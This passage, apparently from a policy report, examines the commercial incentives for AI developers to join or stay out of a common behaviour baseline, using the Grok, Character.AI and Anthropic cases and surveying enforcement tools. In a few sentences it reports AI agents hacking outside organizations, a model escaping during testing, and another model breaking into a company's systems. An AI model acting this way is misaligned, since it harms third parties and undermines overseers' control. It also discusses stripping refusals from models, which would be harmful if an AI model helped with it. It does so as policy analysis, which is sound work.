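The scandal at first seemed to help Grok. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini*, reports that daily downloads of the app rose from around 500,000 in late December to nearly a million in early January, just as the story broke. Grok's share of daily American chatbot app users rose from 12.0 to 15.2 percent in a month. But its share was only 1.6 percent at the start of 2025, so about three quarters of its growth since then came before the scandal. Looser but legal behavior may have contributed to that earlier growth, since Grok offered an anime companion that would take part in sexual fantasies with some prodding. Kantrowitz also reports that 82 percent of Grok's weekly users were men.

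Grok's downloads then fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to a Wall Street Journal report, based on AppMagic data and relayed by Social Media Today. In between, X restricted some of Grok's functions to paying users. The timing fits the idea that people had come for the image tool and lost interest once it was harder to use. But other changes in those months may also have contributed. Senior engineers quit xAI, Musk announced in March that he was rebuilding the company because it "was not built right first time around", and Claude was growing quickly.

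App downloads also leave out people who use Grok inside X. According to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026), monthly users of Grok's features rose 31 percent, from roughly 89 million at the end of 2025 to 117 million on March 31. The app figures alone would suggest that the scandal and the new limits had badly hurt Grok, but the filing's figures show no sign of harm.

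Governments responded at different speeds. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January and restored access within weeks, after xAI agreed to add safeguards. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation that could end in a fine of £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The European Commission opened its own case the same month but had not decided it by December 3, when Vergnolle wrote that European regulators were under intense American pressure to enforce their platform rules less. The extra downloads came within days, while the biggest possible fines were still uncertain more than ten months later. A company that cares mostly about this year's growth could accept the risk of a later fine in exchange for those downloads.

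Paying customers are a better test of commercial success than downloads, and Grok had few. In a survey of about 260,000 people, 0.174 percent paid for Grok, according to Republic World's *Musk's Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead*. The Wall Street Journal also found Grok far behind in corporate adoption. The scandal may have put businesses off, or they may have thought other models did office work better. Musk's company later attracted more paying users with a newer product, Grok Bot. It had 800,000 paid weekly users by November, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Grok Bot is growing fast*, although Musk called the cost of serving them "unsustainably high" compared with the revenue.

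xAI probably did not leave safeguards out of Grok to save money. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. xAI was reportedly spending up to $1 billion a month, so even a team of 100 people who each cost $1 million a year would have added less than 1 percent to its spending. Vergnolle's explanation, that the company gave up safeguards for speed, edginess and market value, seems more plausible.

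### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people create and talk to chatbot characters, often for hours. Several families sued the company, alleging that its chatbots had pushed their children toward suicide or self-harm, and it filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). That statement gives some support to the view that lax behavior ruined the company, but does not establish it.

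The accounts point mainly to the "operational" part. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company itself described its business as unsustainable even without the legal problems. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) has the figures from Koebler's reporting:

| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
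| Highest revenue from subscriptions | $2.8 million |
| Highest revenue from all sources | $5.3 million |
| Computing, average for January to August 2026 | $7.0 million |
| Salaries and benefits, same period | $2.5 million |
| Loss as of August 2026 | $8–9 million |

Character.AI's revenue in its best month ever was less than its average monthly computing bill in 2026, before counting staff and legal costs. The company had tried to earn more, and *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) found that its advertising revenue had grown fivefold in 13 months.

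Character.AI's users were extremely attached to the product, which was part of the company's problem. *Character.AI破产启示录* (杨, 2026) puts the audience at more than 20 million people a month, who spent an average of 75 minutes a day on the service. Only about 139,000 of them, less than 0.7 percent, subscribed. A chatbot company pays for the computing behind every reply, so an extra hour of use costs it more than an extra hour of scrolling costs a social network. Behavior that keeps people talking, which a baseline might well restrict, therefore isn't automatically profitable.

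Character.AI had other problems too. Its founders had left for Google in 2024. According to 杨, Disney hired the former chief executive and about 65 of the technical staff shortly before the bankruptcy, which left the company with just over 20 people. Character.AI had also stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations in November 2025, so its commercial problems in its last year partly reflect its stricter rules.

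The lawsuits may have hurt the sale more than the monthly accounts. None of 28 potential buyers wanted the whole company, and 杨 counts the legal risk among the reasons. On December 2, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the buyer of its platform, for just over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was cash, and that state regulators were resisting the deal ahead of a December court hearing. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million to license some of the technology. The two deals total about 5 percent of the $1 billion at which investors had valued Character.AI in 2023.

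A company with more money might have survived the same lawsuits. Koebler argues that the high costs are common to the industry, but that OpenAI and Anthropic can keep raising cash, and Google and Meta can subsidize AI with advertising. If he is right, legal risk constrains small permissive companies much more than large ones, and organizers of a baseline should worry about the large holdouts.

### Why customers choose Chinese open-weight models

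Chinese developers give away models that compete with the best American ones, and some of those models refuse less. People may choose them for that reason, but they could also be choosing them for price, control or the freedom to adapt the model. Users get all of these in the same download, so adoption alone doesn't show which ones matter to them.

Open-weight models have seen little adoption among ordinary American consumers. Moonshot's Kimi app briefly had more daily downloads than Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity and Copilot in the summer of 2026, around the release of Kimi K3, but Apptopia's September report found that the app's numbers had "dwindled back to irrelevance." But app data exclude most use of open-weight models, because companies run them on their own machines or through a hosting service, and Moonshot can't count those users either.

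Businesses that explain their choice of model usually mention price. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. Character.AI cut its costs by adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own. A company is unlikely to announce that it chose a model because it would misbehave, but it is hard to see how misbehavior would have helped either of these two.

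Businesses may also choose open-weight models for control. A business that holds the weights can keep customers' data in-house, and no supplier can raise its prices or shut off its account. It is sometimes hard to tell whether a business wants control or fewer refusals. Closed models had refused to help Hugging Face after the July 2026 attack, so fewer refusals were a real and legitimate reason for it to switch.

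Many Chinese models avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors, so they aren't looser on everything. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions about those subjects and published the new model. Here a commercial company also removed a developer's rules, though nobody would expect a baseline to contain those rules.

If people mainly wanted a model without refusals, they could download a modified version of Llama or Gemma for free instead of using a Chinese model. Such versions are only a small part of what Hugging Face offers, which suggests that demand for them is real but limited. This evidence is imperfect because a model's share of the catalog doesn't measure how much people use it. A better test would compare downloads of an original model with downloads of its modified versions. Their price and underlying ability would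 be nearly the same, so the difference in downloads would come mostly from the refusals.

Chinese developers have also lost customers for reasons unrelated to a behavior baseline. Australia, Taiwan and other governments banned DeepSeek from official devices in early 2025, mainly over data and security concerns. Signing a promise about refusals would probably not have prevented the bans.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

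Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department was the opposite case, in which the developer's rules were stricter than its customer wanted. In February 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep military contractors from using Claude in their defense work. Anthropic sued, and the first court rulings, in March and April, were split.

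OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours, and xAI had already agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems. Displacement here covered a whole contract, which shows how little one company's refusal can change what a large customer can buy. However, OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits, so some of the restraint may have survived the change of supplier.

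The contract was worth up to $200 million over two years. That averages $100 million a year, less than 1 percent of the $14 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic reported that month. The label was potentially much more serious, because so many large companies do some work for the military. Anthropic's executives told the court that the label could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026 sales.

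The company's growth outweighed any such loss. By Anthropic's account, its annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in early April. TechCrunch reported estimates from the data company Sensor Tower that on February 28, the day after OpenAI's announcement, American downloads of Claude rose 51 percent from the day before and removals of ChatGPT rose 295 percent. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) shows Claude's share of daily American chatbot app users rising from 1.5 percent in January to 13.1 percent in April, while ChatGPT's fell from 45.3 to 38.1 percent.

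A principled stand may have won Anthropic some of these users. But Fortune (2026) described Anthropic's "enterprise momentum" on February 5, three weeks before the break with the government. That same month, Anthropic released a stronger model and advertised during the Super Bowl. Its coding tools were also selling well, and the companies buying them probably care little about a policy on autonomous weapons.

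Grok's experience is another reason to be careful, because its downloads jumped in January during a scandal over too few limits, while Claude's peaked in March after a dispute over too many. Both companies were getting heavy news coverage, which may have brought in people who had no strong view about limits. The two apps fared differently afterward. Claude's downloads had fallen 57 percent from their peak by August, twice the drop for the eight leading apps together, but it still had 14.4 percent of daily users, about eleven times its share in December. Many of the newcomers evidently found it useful.

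Anthropic went public in November 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, the shares closed up 17 percent on their first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Investors were willing to buy shares in a developer with a record of refusing a powerful customer, but they were paying for expected growth, and nobody knows whether they would have paid more or less for the same company without its limits. It is fair to conclude that strict rules are compatible with very fast growth, but not that the rules caused the growth.

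### What users and business buyers prefer

Experiments on users control for more factors than company histories do. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Ethical refusals won much less often than ordinary answers, and less often than refusals for technical reasons, such as lacking access to a file. Ethical refusals did less badly when the request was highly sensitive and when the refusal was detailed and fitted the situation. The site's visitors aren't typical customers, and some send provocative prompts to see what happens.

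Users' reactions seem to depend heavily on how a model refuses. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng and colleagues had 480 people rate answers to a range of requests. Giving general information without the dangerous details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. A member of a baseline could therefore avoid much of the commercial cost of refusing by giving such partial answers, if the baseline allows them.

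Rules against flattery may be harder to sell to users. Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), ran two experiments with about 1,600 people who discussed personal conflicts with an AI. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Early tests had similarly suggested that users liked the overly flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Kantrowitz describes some users' grief when the company retired GPT-4o altogether in February 2026.

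Developers probably have a stronger commercial incentive to stay out of rules about flattery and companionship than rules about weapons, because few paying customers ever encounter the weapons rules. Users also can't easily tell when a chatbot is flattering them, so they won't reward a developer that stops it.

A developer can refuse a request without losing the customer. Fortune cites Apptopia's finding that one in five AI users has more than one chatbot app, and such a person can take a refused request elsewhere and keep the subscription. Apptopia also found that about 68 percent of the heaviest users were still heavy users a month later and almost none quit, whereas half of occasional users stopped each month. A refusal that annoys only occasional users may therefore cost a developer little revenue, since many of them were about to leave anyway.

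Evidence on business buyers is thinner and comes mostly from interested parties. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical leaders for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. Only 11 percent had switched suppliers in the past year, and Menlo concluded that performance drove their decisions more than price. Businesses may still care about safety, as they do in Tsoy's model, but treat it as a minimum that every serious supplier meets. In that case, a baseline label would help a developer keep business customers but not win many new ones.

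### How to measure the effect of joining

None of these cases compares the same product with and without membership. Meta rejected a text but may have followed much of it. Nobody is known to have invited Character.AI to join anything, and Anthropic set its own limits. Each company also chose its position with its customers in mind, so even a perfect correlation between strictness and sales could arise just because companies with cautious customers adopt strict rules.

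A developer could measure the effect by randomly assigning new users to three versions of the same chatbot:

| Group | Does the model follow the common rules? | Does the user see the baseline's label? |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no |
| C | no | no |

The difference between A and B is the value of the label, and the difference between B and C is the cost of the rules. Comparing A with C gives the overall effect of joining on these users. No group gets the label without the rules, because that would deceive people. The developer should test only rules it can safely relax, such as limits on flattery or on prompts to keep chatting, and keep the refusals about weapons in place for everyone.

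The experiment would need few users by the standards of a popular chatbot. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs 16*p*(1 − *p*)/δ² users, where *p* is the share who stay and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. With that many users, the experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual level of statistical significance. If half of occasional users leave each month, detecting a change of one percentage point requires 40,000 users per group, or 120,000 across the three groups.

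Business customers are harder to study because there are fewer of them. A supplier with 1,500 business clients and a 90 percent annual renewal rate could put 500 in each group, but would reliably detect only a change in renewals of about 5 percentage points or more. Researchers could add a survey experiment in which purchasing managers choose between imaginary suppliers that differ at random in price, performance and membership. Survey choices don't always match what people buy, but they would show roughly how large a discount a holdout would have to offer.

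Even a good experiment of this kind would miss some later effects, since a lawsuit may take years to arrive and press coverage could make a little-known label valuable. The label's value would also change as rivals joined, so several developers would have to run the test and repeat it as membership grew. Large chatbot companies already routinely compare versions of their products on random groups of users, so some of them probably know how a stricter rule affects retention. Prospective members could agree to share those results before they negotiate the rules, although a company that revealed it loses few users under stricter rules would have less to bargain with.

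## What could make staying out costly

The commercial record gives organizers little reason to think that customers alone will push a holdout into joining. Governments, courts, insurers and the companies that distribute models could all raise the cost of staying out. In the six-developer example, adopting the rules left a developer 2.5 units worse off, so the average penalty for a holdout would have to exceed 2.5 units to change its mind. If the authorities caught only half of offenders, the penalty for those caught would have to exceed 5 units.

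Most available tools penalize conduct the baseline would forbid, whether or not the developer has signed it. They put little pressure on a company that follows the rules without joining, which seems right, since its models do no extra harm. They also avoid a weakness of members-only rewards, which a developer can collect by signing and then ignoring the rules.

### What signing the EU Code is worth

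Meta has the same duties under the AI Act even though it refused to sign the EU Code, because signing only changes how a developer proves that it complies. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) promises to focus on whether companies that adopt the Code keep to it. Other companies have to report their own measures and explain how these satisfy the law, for example with a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. They may also get more requests for information and for access to their models, because officials know less about how they work.

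A holdout therefore has to measure itself against the Code anyway, so refusing to sign avoids less than it seems to. A company that signs only some chapters gets the advantage of signing only for those chapters. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that xAI still had to find another way to show that it met the duties in the chapters it skipped.

The Commission may also reduce a fine for a developer that has carried out commitments in line with the Code. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, so it could be fined up to about $6 billion, and even a one-fifth reduction in that fine would save it about $1.2 billion. But the guidelines don't specify the size of the reduction, and a company that expects never to pay a fine won't value it much.

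This advantage may not last, because the Code is a stopgap until Europe adopts formal technical standards. A developer that meets those standards will get a legal presumption that it complies, which the Code doesn't offer. Meta could then follow the standards without signing the Code and be in a stronger legal position than signatories are now.

### The first months of enforcement

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests on August 24. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which is based on an interview with the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission asked some developers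 of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions. A company that ignores a formal request gets another one, and after that it risks a fine.

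Virkkunen said the European Commission sent the safety questions to only some developers because it was already in close contact with others. Signing may help a company get that kind of contact. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* promises support to all developers but "especially" to signatories. But the Commission didn't name the companies it wrote to, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta had to answer more questions than the signatories.

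Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, even though both had signed, over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays that the Commission later asked for more details, including how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It isn't clear that the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. If it doesn't, neither signatories nor holdouts risk action under it over such incidents.

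Checking compliance is difficult with few staff, and the Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, several safety organizations, two members of the European Parliament and a group of researchers complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations and to be ready to use evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, which give it some other sources of information.

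The EU has asked AI companies, including some in Asia, for information on their safety and transparency measures, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). But European law hardly applies to people who remove a model's refusals. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. The Commission's rough test is whether the change took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

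### Government contracts

A government can also refuse to buy from holdouts. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a version of this based on how models behave. A randomly selected council of 100 Americans would take a three-month course on AI and then choose three "constitutions", documents like the one Anthropic writes for Claude. AI companies and research organizations could submit texts, as could members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. CAISI, the government's AI testing center, would evaluate models trained on each text. To win federal contracts, a developer would have to train a model on one of the three constitutions.

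Frazier expects few developers to give up lucrative federal contracts. He may be too optimistic about the largest ones, since Anthropic's Defense Department contract was worth less than 1 percent of its revenue. He also expects large companies and nonprofits to prefer models that meet the federal standard. This would matter much more than the contracts, and it is plausible, because a buyer without safety staff could copy the government's choice. But Frazier would let developers sell other models trained to different standards, so a holdout could build one compliant model for federal agencies and leave its consumer chatbot unchanged.

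Public purchasing can also push developers to drop rules. The Defense Department used it to demand that Anthropic give up two of its limits. A July 2025 order by Trump requires federal agencies to buy language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Conditions on behavior are therefore feasible, but whoever is in office can choose them. Frazier's council would take some of that choice away from politicians. The council would still have little effect on Chinese developers, which sell almost nothing to American agencies, or on people who alter weights.

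### Lawsuits and the standard of care

A developer that never signs may still have to explain in court why it was less careful than its competitors. Someone who sues for negligence must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts often judge this by what similar companies do. If a voluntary practice becomes common and experts agree that it is sound, it can count against a company that ignores it, even one that never agreed to follow it.

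Wildeford draws on a legal paper by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, which describes three situations in which a developer might be liable. The developer might carelessly build a system that creates a damaging computer worm, its AI might pursue a goal in a harmful way, or it might fail to add reasonable safeguards against malicious use. The last situation is the closest to what a rule about refusals would cover. Suppose five of six developers train their models not to explain how to grow a pathogen, and an attacker uses the sixth developer's model. The victims' lawyers can point to the other five as proof that the safeguard was known and affordable.

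The sixth developer could reply that the attacker would have found the same answer elsewhere. This defense becomes stronger as the number of capable models without the rule grows, so displacement weakens liability as well as the baseline.

Whether a company followed common practice doesn't settle whether it is liable. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. The court held the owner responsible even though radios weren't yet standard on tugs. By the same reasoning, a member couldn't defend itself just by showing that it had met a weak baseline.

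Lawsuits are a better check than most voluntary audits because the victims' lawyers can obtain internal documents. But a lawsuit comes only after someone has been hurt, and the victims have to find a defendant who can pay. A Chinese laboratory with no property in the United States could ignore an American judgment, and a hobbyist who removes the refusals from a model is often anonymous and rarely has enough money to pay damages.

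### Mandatory insurance

Even a large company can't lose more than it owns. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the expected loss to the developer's owners is only $100 million, so liability gives them no reason to spend more than that on prevention.

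Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer that has to pay for damage will try to prevent it. The insurer can inspect its customers, charge riskier ones more, require certain safety practices, or refuse to cover a company. Coverage can also make a company careless, so insurance helps only if the insurer's efforts outweigh that effect. Insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to fill in checklists instead of improving.

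Trout wants the law to require insurance only for catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude, because customers and courts already give companies more reason to prevent routine product accidents. The few leading developers would ideally share one specialized mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A developer couldn't meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer, because it would still carry its own risk. Trout doesn't expect such a mutual to form without a law requiring it.

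An insurer like this could charge holdouts more. Suppose the baseline lowers a developer's yearly chance of causing a $20 billion loss from 0.5 to 0.3 percent. Before the insurer's other costs, a fair premium would fall from $100 million to $60 million, so a holdout would pay $40 million a year more than a member. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so the insurer would have to rely on expert judgment and inspections. It would also have no interest in rules against flattery, because flattery is unlikely to cause a loss that the policy covers.

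### How nuclear operators police one another

Trout's case studies of catastrophic insurance include nuclear power. American law requires every operator to help pay for a serious accident at any other operator's plant, and its share can exceed $150 million for each reactor it owns. After Three Mile Island, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect and grade each plant, and chief executives learn their peers' grades. The operators' mutual insurer requires them to belong to the institute and takes its grades into account.

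In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his study of the institute, the political scientist Joseph Rees emphasized that it could rely on a government regulator to act if an operator ignored the institute. In 1987 that regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been asleep on duty. The institute had criticized the plant for years, but peer pressure hadn't been enough to fix its problems.

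This arrangement would be harder to copy in AI. Most American utilities at the time had local monopolies, so a company lost no customers by helping another run its plant safely. AI developers compete for the same customers, and antitrust law limits how closely they may cooperate. They also don't need a license to operate, so no regulator can withdraw one. The nuclear example is more encouraging about reaching foreign developers. Operators from both sides of the Cold War founded a similar international association in 1989 because, after the Chernobyl disaster, they all feared another accident.

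### Hosts, clouds and app stores

Most people get their AI models through a small number of companies. Hugging Face distributes open-weight models, Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out the computers that run the large ones, and Apple and Google decide which apps their phone stores carry. Any of these companies could test a model before accepting it and turn it away if it doesn't meet the common baseline. A holdout would then lose its easiest route to customers.

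MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks an American ban on models that fail a safety assessment could work through hosts and cloud companies. The AI reporter Tony Peng wrote that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate users. MacCarthy answers that bans on guns and child sexual abuse material are worthwhile even though criminals break them. He argues that a banned model would move to the dark web, where ordinary companies wouldn't want to look for it. He considers foreign hosts and cloud companies the harder problem.

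But weights are much easier to copy than guns. In early 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it as a torrent, which lets people share a file without a central host. A small model can run on a home computer. A large one needs expensive hardware, so cloud companies have more control over it, but they would have to check what their customers run. Many businesses choose open weights to keep their data private, and they would probably object to such checks.

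Hosts could do more about the applications built on modified models, because these need somewhere to run and a way to find users. Regulators can also put pressure on such intermediaries. A political consultant faced a $6 million fine for using phone calls with a fake recording of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in 2024. As Wildeford notes, a phone company that had carried the calls also faced a fine, in its case $1 million for failing to verify caller IDs.

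Distributors rarely volunteer to cut off a holdout. In January 2026 three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove Grok from their app stores after it was used to digitally undress people in photos, but both stores still offered it months later. An agreement among members to deny a holdout their cloud services would also look like a boycott, which probably carries the greatest antitrust risk.

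### Tests required by law

A government could require a model to pass a safety test before release. That would turn part of the baseline into law, and a holdout could not legally sell a model that failed. Amodei called for such tests in July, for both open and closed models. MacCarthy also wants them, and criticizes the Trump administration's voluntary review program because it apparently leaves out open-weight models. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems during a test, and Meta plans to release the weights of version 1.2. If the program exempts open-weight models, version 1.2 would skip the review, even though Meta could not recall the weights once they were released.

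Testers can remove an open-weight model's refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and judge the model by what it can do without them. This is one reply to critics who say that testing such a model is pointless when people can remove its safeguards in minutes. MacCarthy replies instead that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, through fine-tuning or distillation. That reply is weaker because a closed model's developer can refuse to offer fine-tuning or monitor how customers use it.

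The tests are still immature. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) points out that small changes in a question's wording can alter the result. It cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which wrote in 2024 that tests couldn't certify a system as safe. It also cites the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model without a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that shows the ability in a test isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon.

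Much therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the government must prove that a model is dangerous, uncertain tests will let most models through. If developers must prove that their models are safe, as the researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose, the same tests could block most of the capable ones.

MacCarthy would require every developer, foreign or domestic, to comply with American safety rules to get access to the American market. He thinks this would also give the United States more leverage in talks with China. The requirement would apply to Chinese companies that want American customers, but not to someone who downloads their weights from a server abroad. The proposed tests cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment, so most rules about honesty or flattery would stay voluntary.

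### Chip controls

Chip controls can affect a foreign developer that sells nothing in the United States. Scholefield and colleagues cite research describing computing power as detectable, excludable and quantifiable, because it depends on physical chips from a few suppliers. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Before that, Chinese laboratories could use chips abroad that they weren't allowed to import.

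Chip controls don't depend on how a developer's models behave. A Chinese laboratory that adopted every rule in a baseline would face the same chip licensing requirements as one that adopted none, so the controls give it no reason to join. The government could change that by making licenses easier to get for developers that pass safety tests. But in Anthropic's July statement, Amodei supports chip controls mainly to keep authoritarian governments from gaining military superiority, and someone with that aim wouldn't want to give them more chips in exchange for models that are better at refusing harmful requests.

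Chip controls could still make members' refusals more useful by slowing the development of the models that people turn to instead. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to the controlled chips. Suppose each release is three months behind the best closed models, and the lag then grows by a month every month until the next release. The average lag would be six months if releases were six months apart and nine months if they were a year apart. The extra three months would disappear if another developer released a good model in the meantime, and smuggling or distillation would reduce them.

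### Which outsiders each tool reaches

The EU Code and the chip rule are the only tools in the table that are in force as described. Courts can already hear negligence suits, but how they will treat AI developers is uncertain.

| Tool | Who applies it | What a holdout loses | How compliance is checked | Commercial rivals | Developers abroad | People who alter weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
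| Legal advantage of the EU Code | European Commission | an easier way to prove compliance, possibly a lower fine | reports, information requests, evaluations | yes | if they sell in Europe | hardly |
| Government contracts | public agencies | public sales, perhaps some private ones | tests of the model offered | yes | hardly | no |
| Negligence suits | courts | damages | documents and experts, after harm | yes | if they have property to seize | rarely |
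| Mandatory insurance | insurers, under a law | higher premiums or loss of cover | inspections | yes | if the law covers them | no |
| Refusal to distribute | hosts, clouds, app stores | easy access to users | tests before listing | yes | partly | partly |
| Mandatory testing | governments | the right to sell | tests before release | yes | if they want the market | only through hosts |
| Chip controls | US government | nothing for staying out as such | export licenses | no | yes | no |

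Every tool that depends on a developer's conduct works best on commercial rivals, which already have the most reason to behave well. People who alter a model's weights escape nearly all of these tools. The tools could therefore bring many more developers into a baseline but do little to stop determined attackers.

### Whether the big companies would benefit most

The usual objection is that rules like these protect established companies. David Sacks made this complaint about Anthropic in the July dispute over open weights, and it has some basis. If a round of safety tests costs $5 million, that is 0.01 percent of revenue for a developer with $50 billion and 25 percent for a startup with $20 million.

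Fines can also fall harder on small companies. Under the AI Act, a company with €50 million in revenue could be fined up to €15 million, or 30 percent of its revenue, while the limit for a very large company is 3 percent. In the United States, a bill that two senators introduced in September 2026 would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). One continuing violation could therefore cost about $91 million a year, which would ruin a startup but take less than 0.2 percent of the revenue of a $50 billion company. Regulators can ask for less than these maximums, but a small company has to plan for the possibility that they won't.

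Not all small companies want weaker enforcement. Many build on other developers' models and suffer when those models misbehave. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quotes the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, complaining that Europe had met OpenAI's Hugging Face incident with "silence".

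The standard reply to the objection is to exempt less capable models, as Amodei and some industry groups suggest, which would leave out most startups and universities. But the threshold is hard to set. Many laws and proposals base it on the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international agreements with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold range.

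Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today will take about 10²⁴ in two years, so an equally dangerous model will fall well below the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues describe computation as a first filter, which regulators would have to revise regularly. A cheap test of dangerous abilities for models near the threshold would help catch those the filter misses.

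An exemption based on a company's business model would fit the purpose less well, because whether a developer makes money is a poor guide to how much harm its model could do. The AI Act exempts some open-source developers from certain duties, but only if they don't charge for the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer doesn't qualify if it lets academics use its model for free but charges businesses, or if it offers the model only on its own website with advertising.

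### Voluntary in name only

Another objection is that a baseline is no longer voluntary once staying out has serious enough consequences. MacCarthy describes the American review program as "voluntary in name only", because a company that doesn't cooperate could face export controls or some other intervention. The European Commission could go further by formally approving a code of practice, which would give the code general validity throughout the EU.

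Meta could refuse to sign the EU Code knowing roughly what would follow, which was more paperwork and more questions, and the law gave it another way to comply. That kind of pressure leaves a developer a choice. A company facing an unspecified threat can't weigh the consequences of refusing, and it can't challenge the threat in court if it is never written down. Vague threats mostly get companies to sign, and they probably lead more of them to pretend to comply, since a company that signs out of fear has no particular wish to follow the rules.

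Wildeford considers it normal for voluntary rules to become law later. Airlines, for example, adopted common safety practices through their industry associations, and governments later based regulations on those practices. On this view, a voluntary period is useful because it shows which rules work before they become mandatory.

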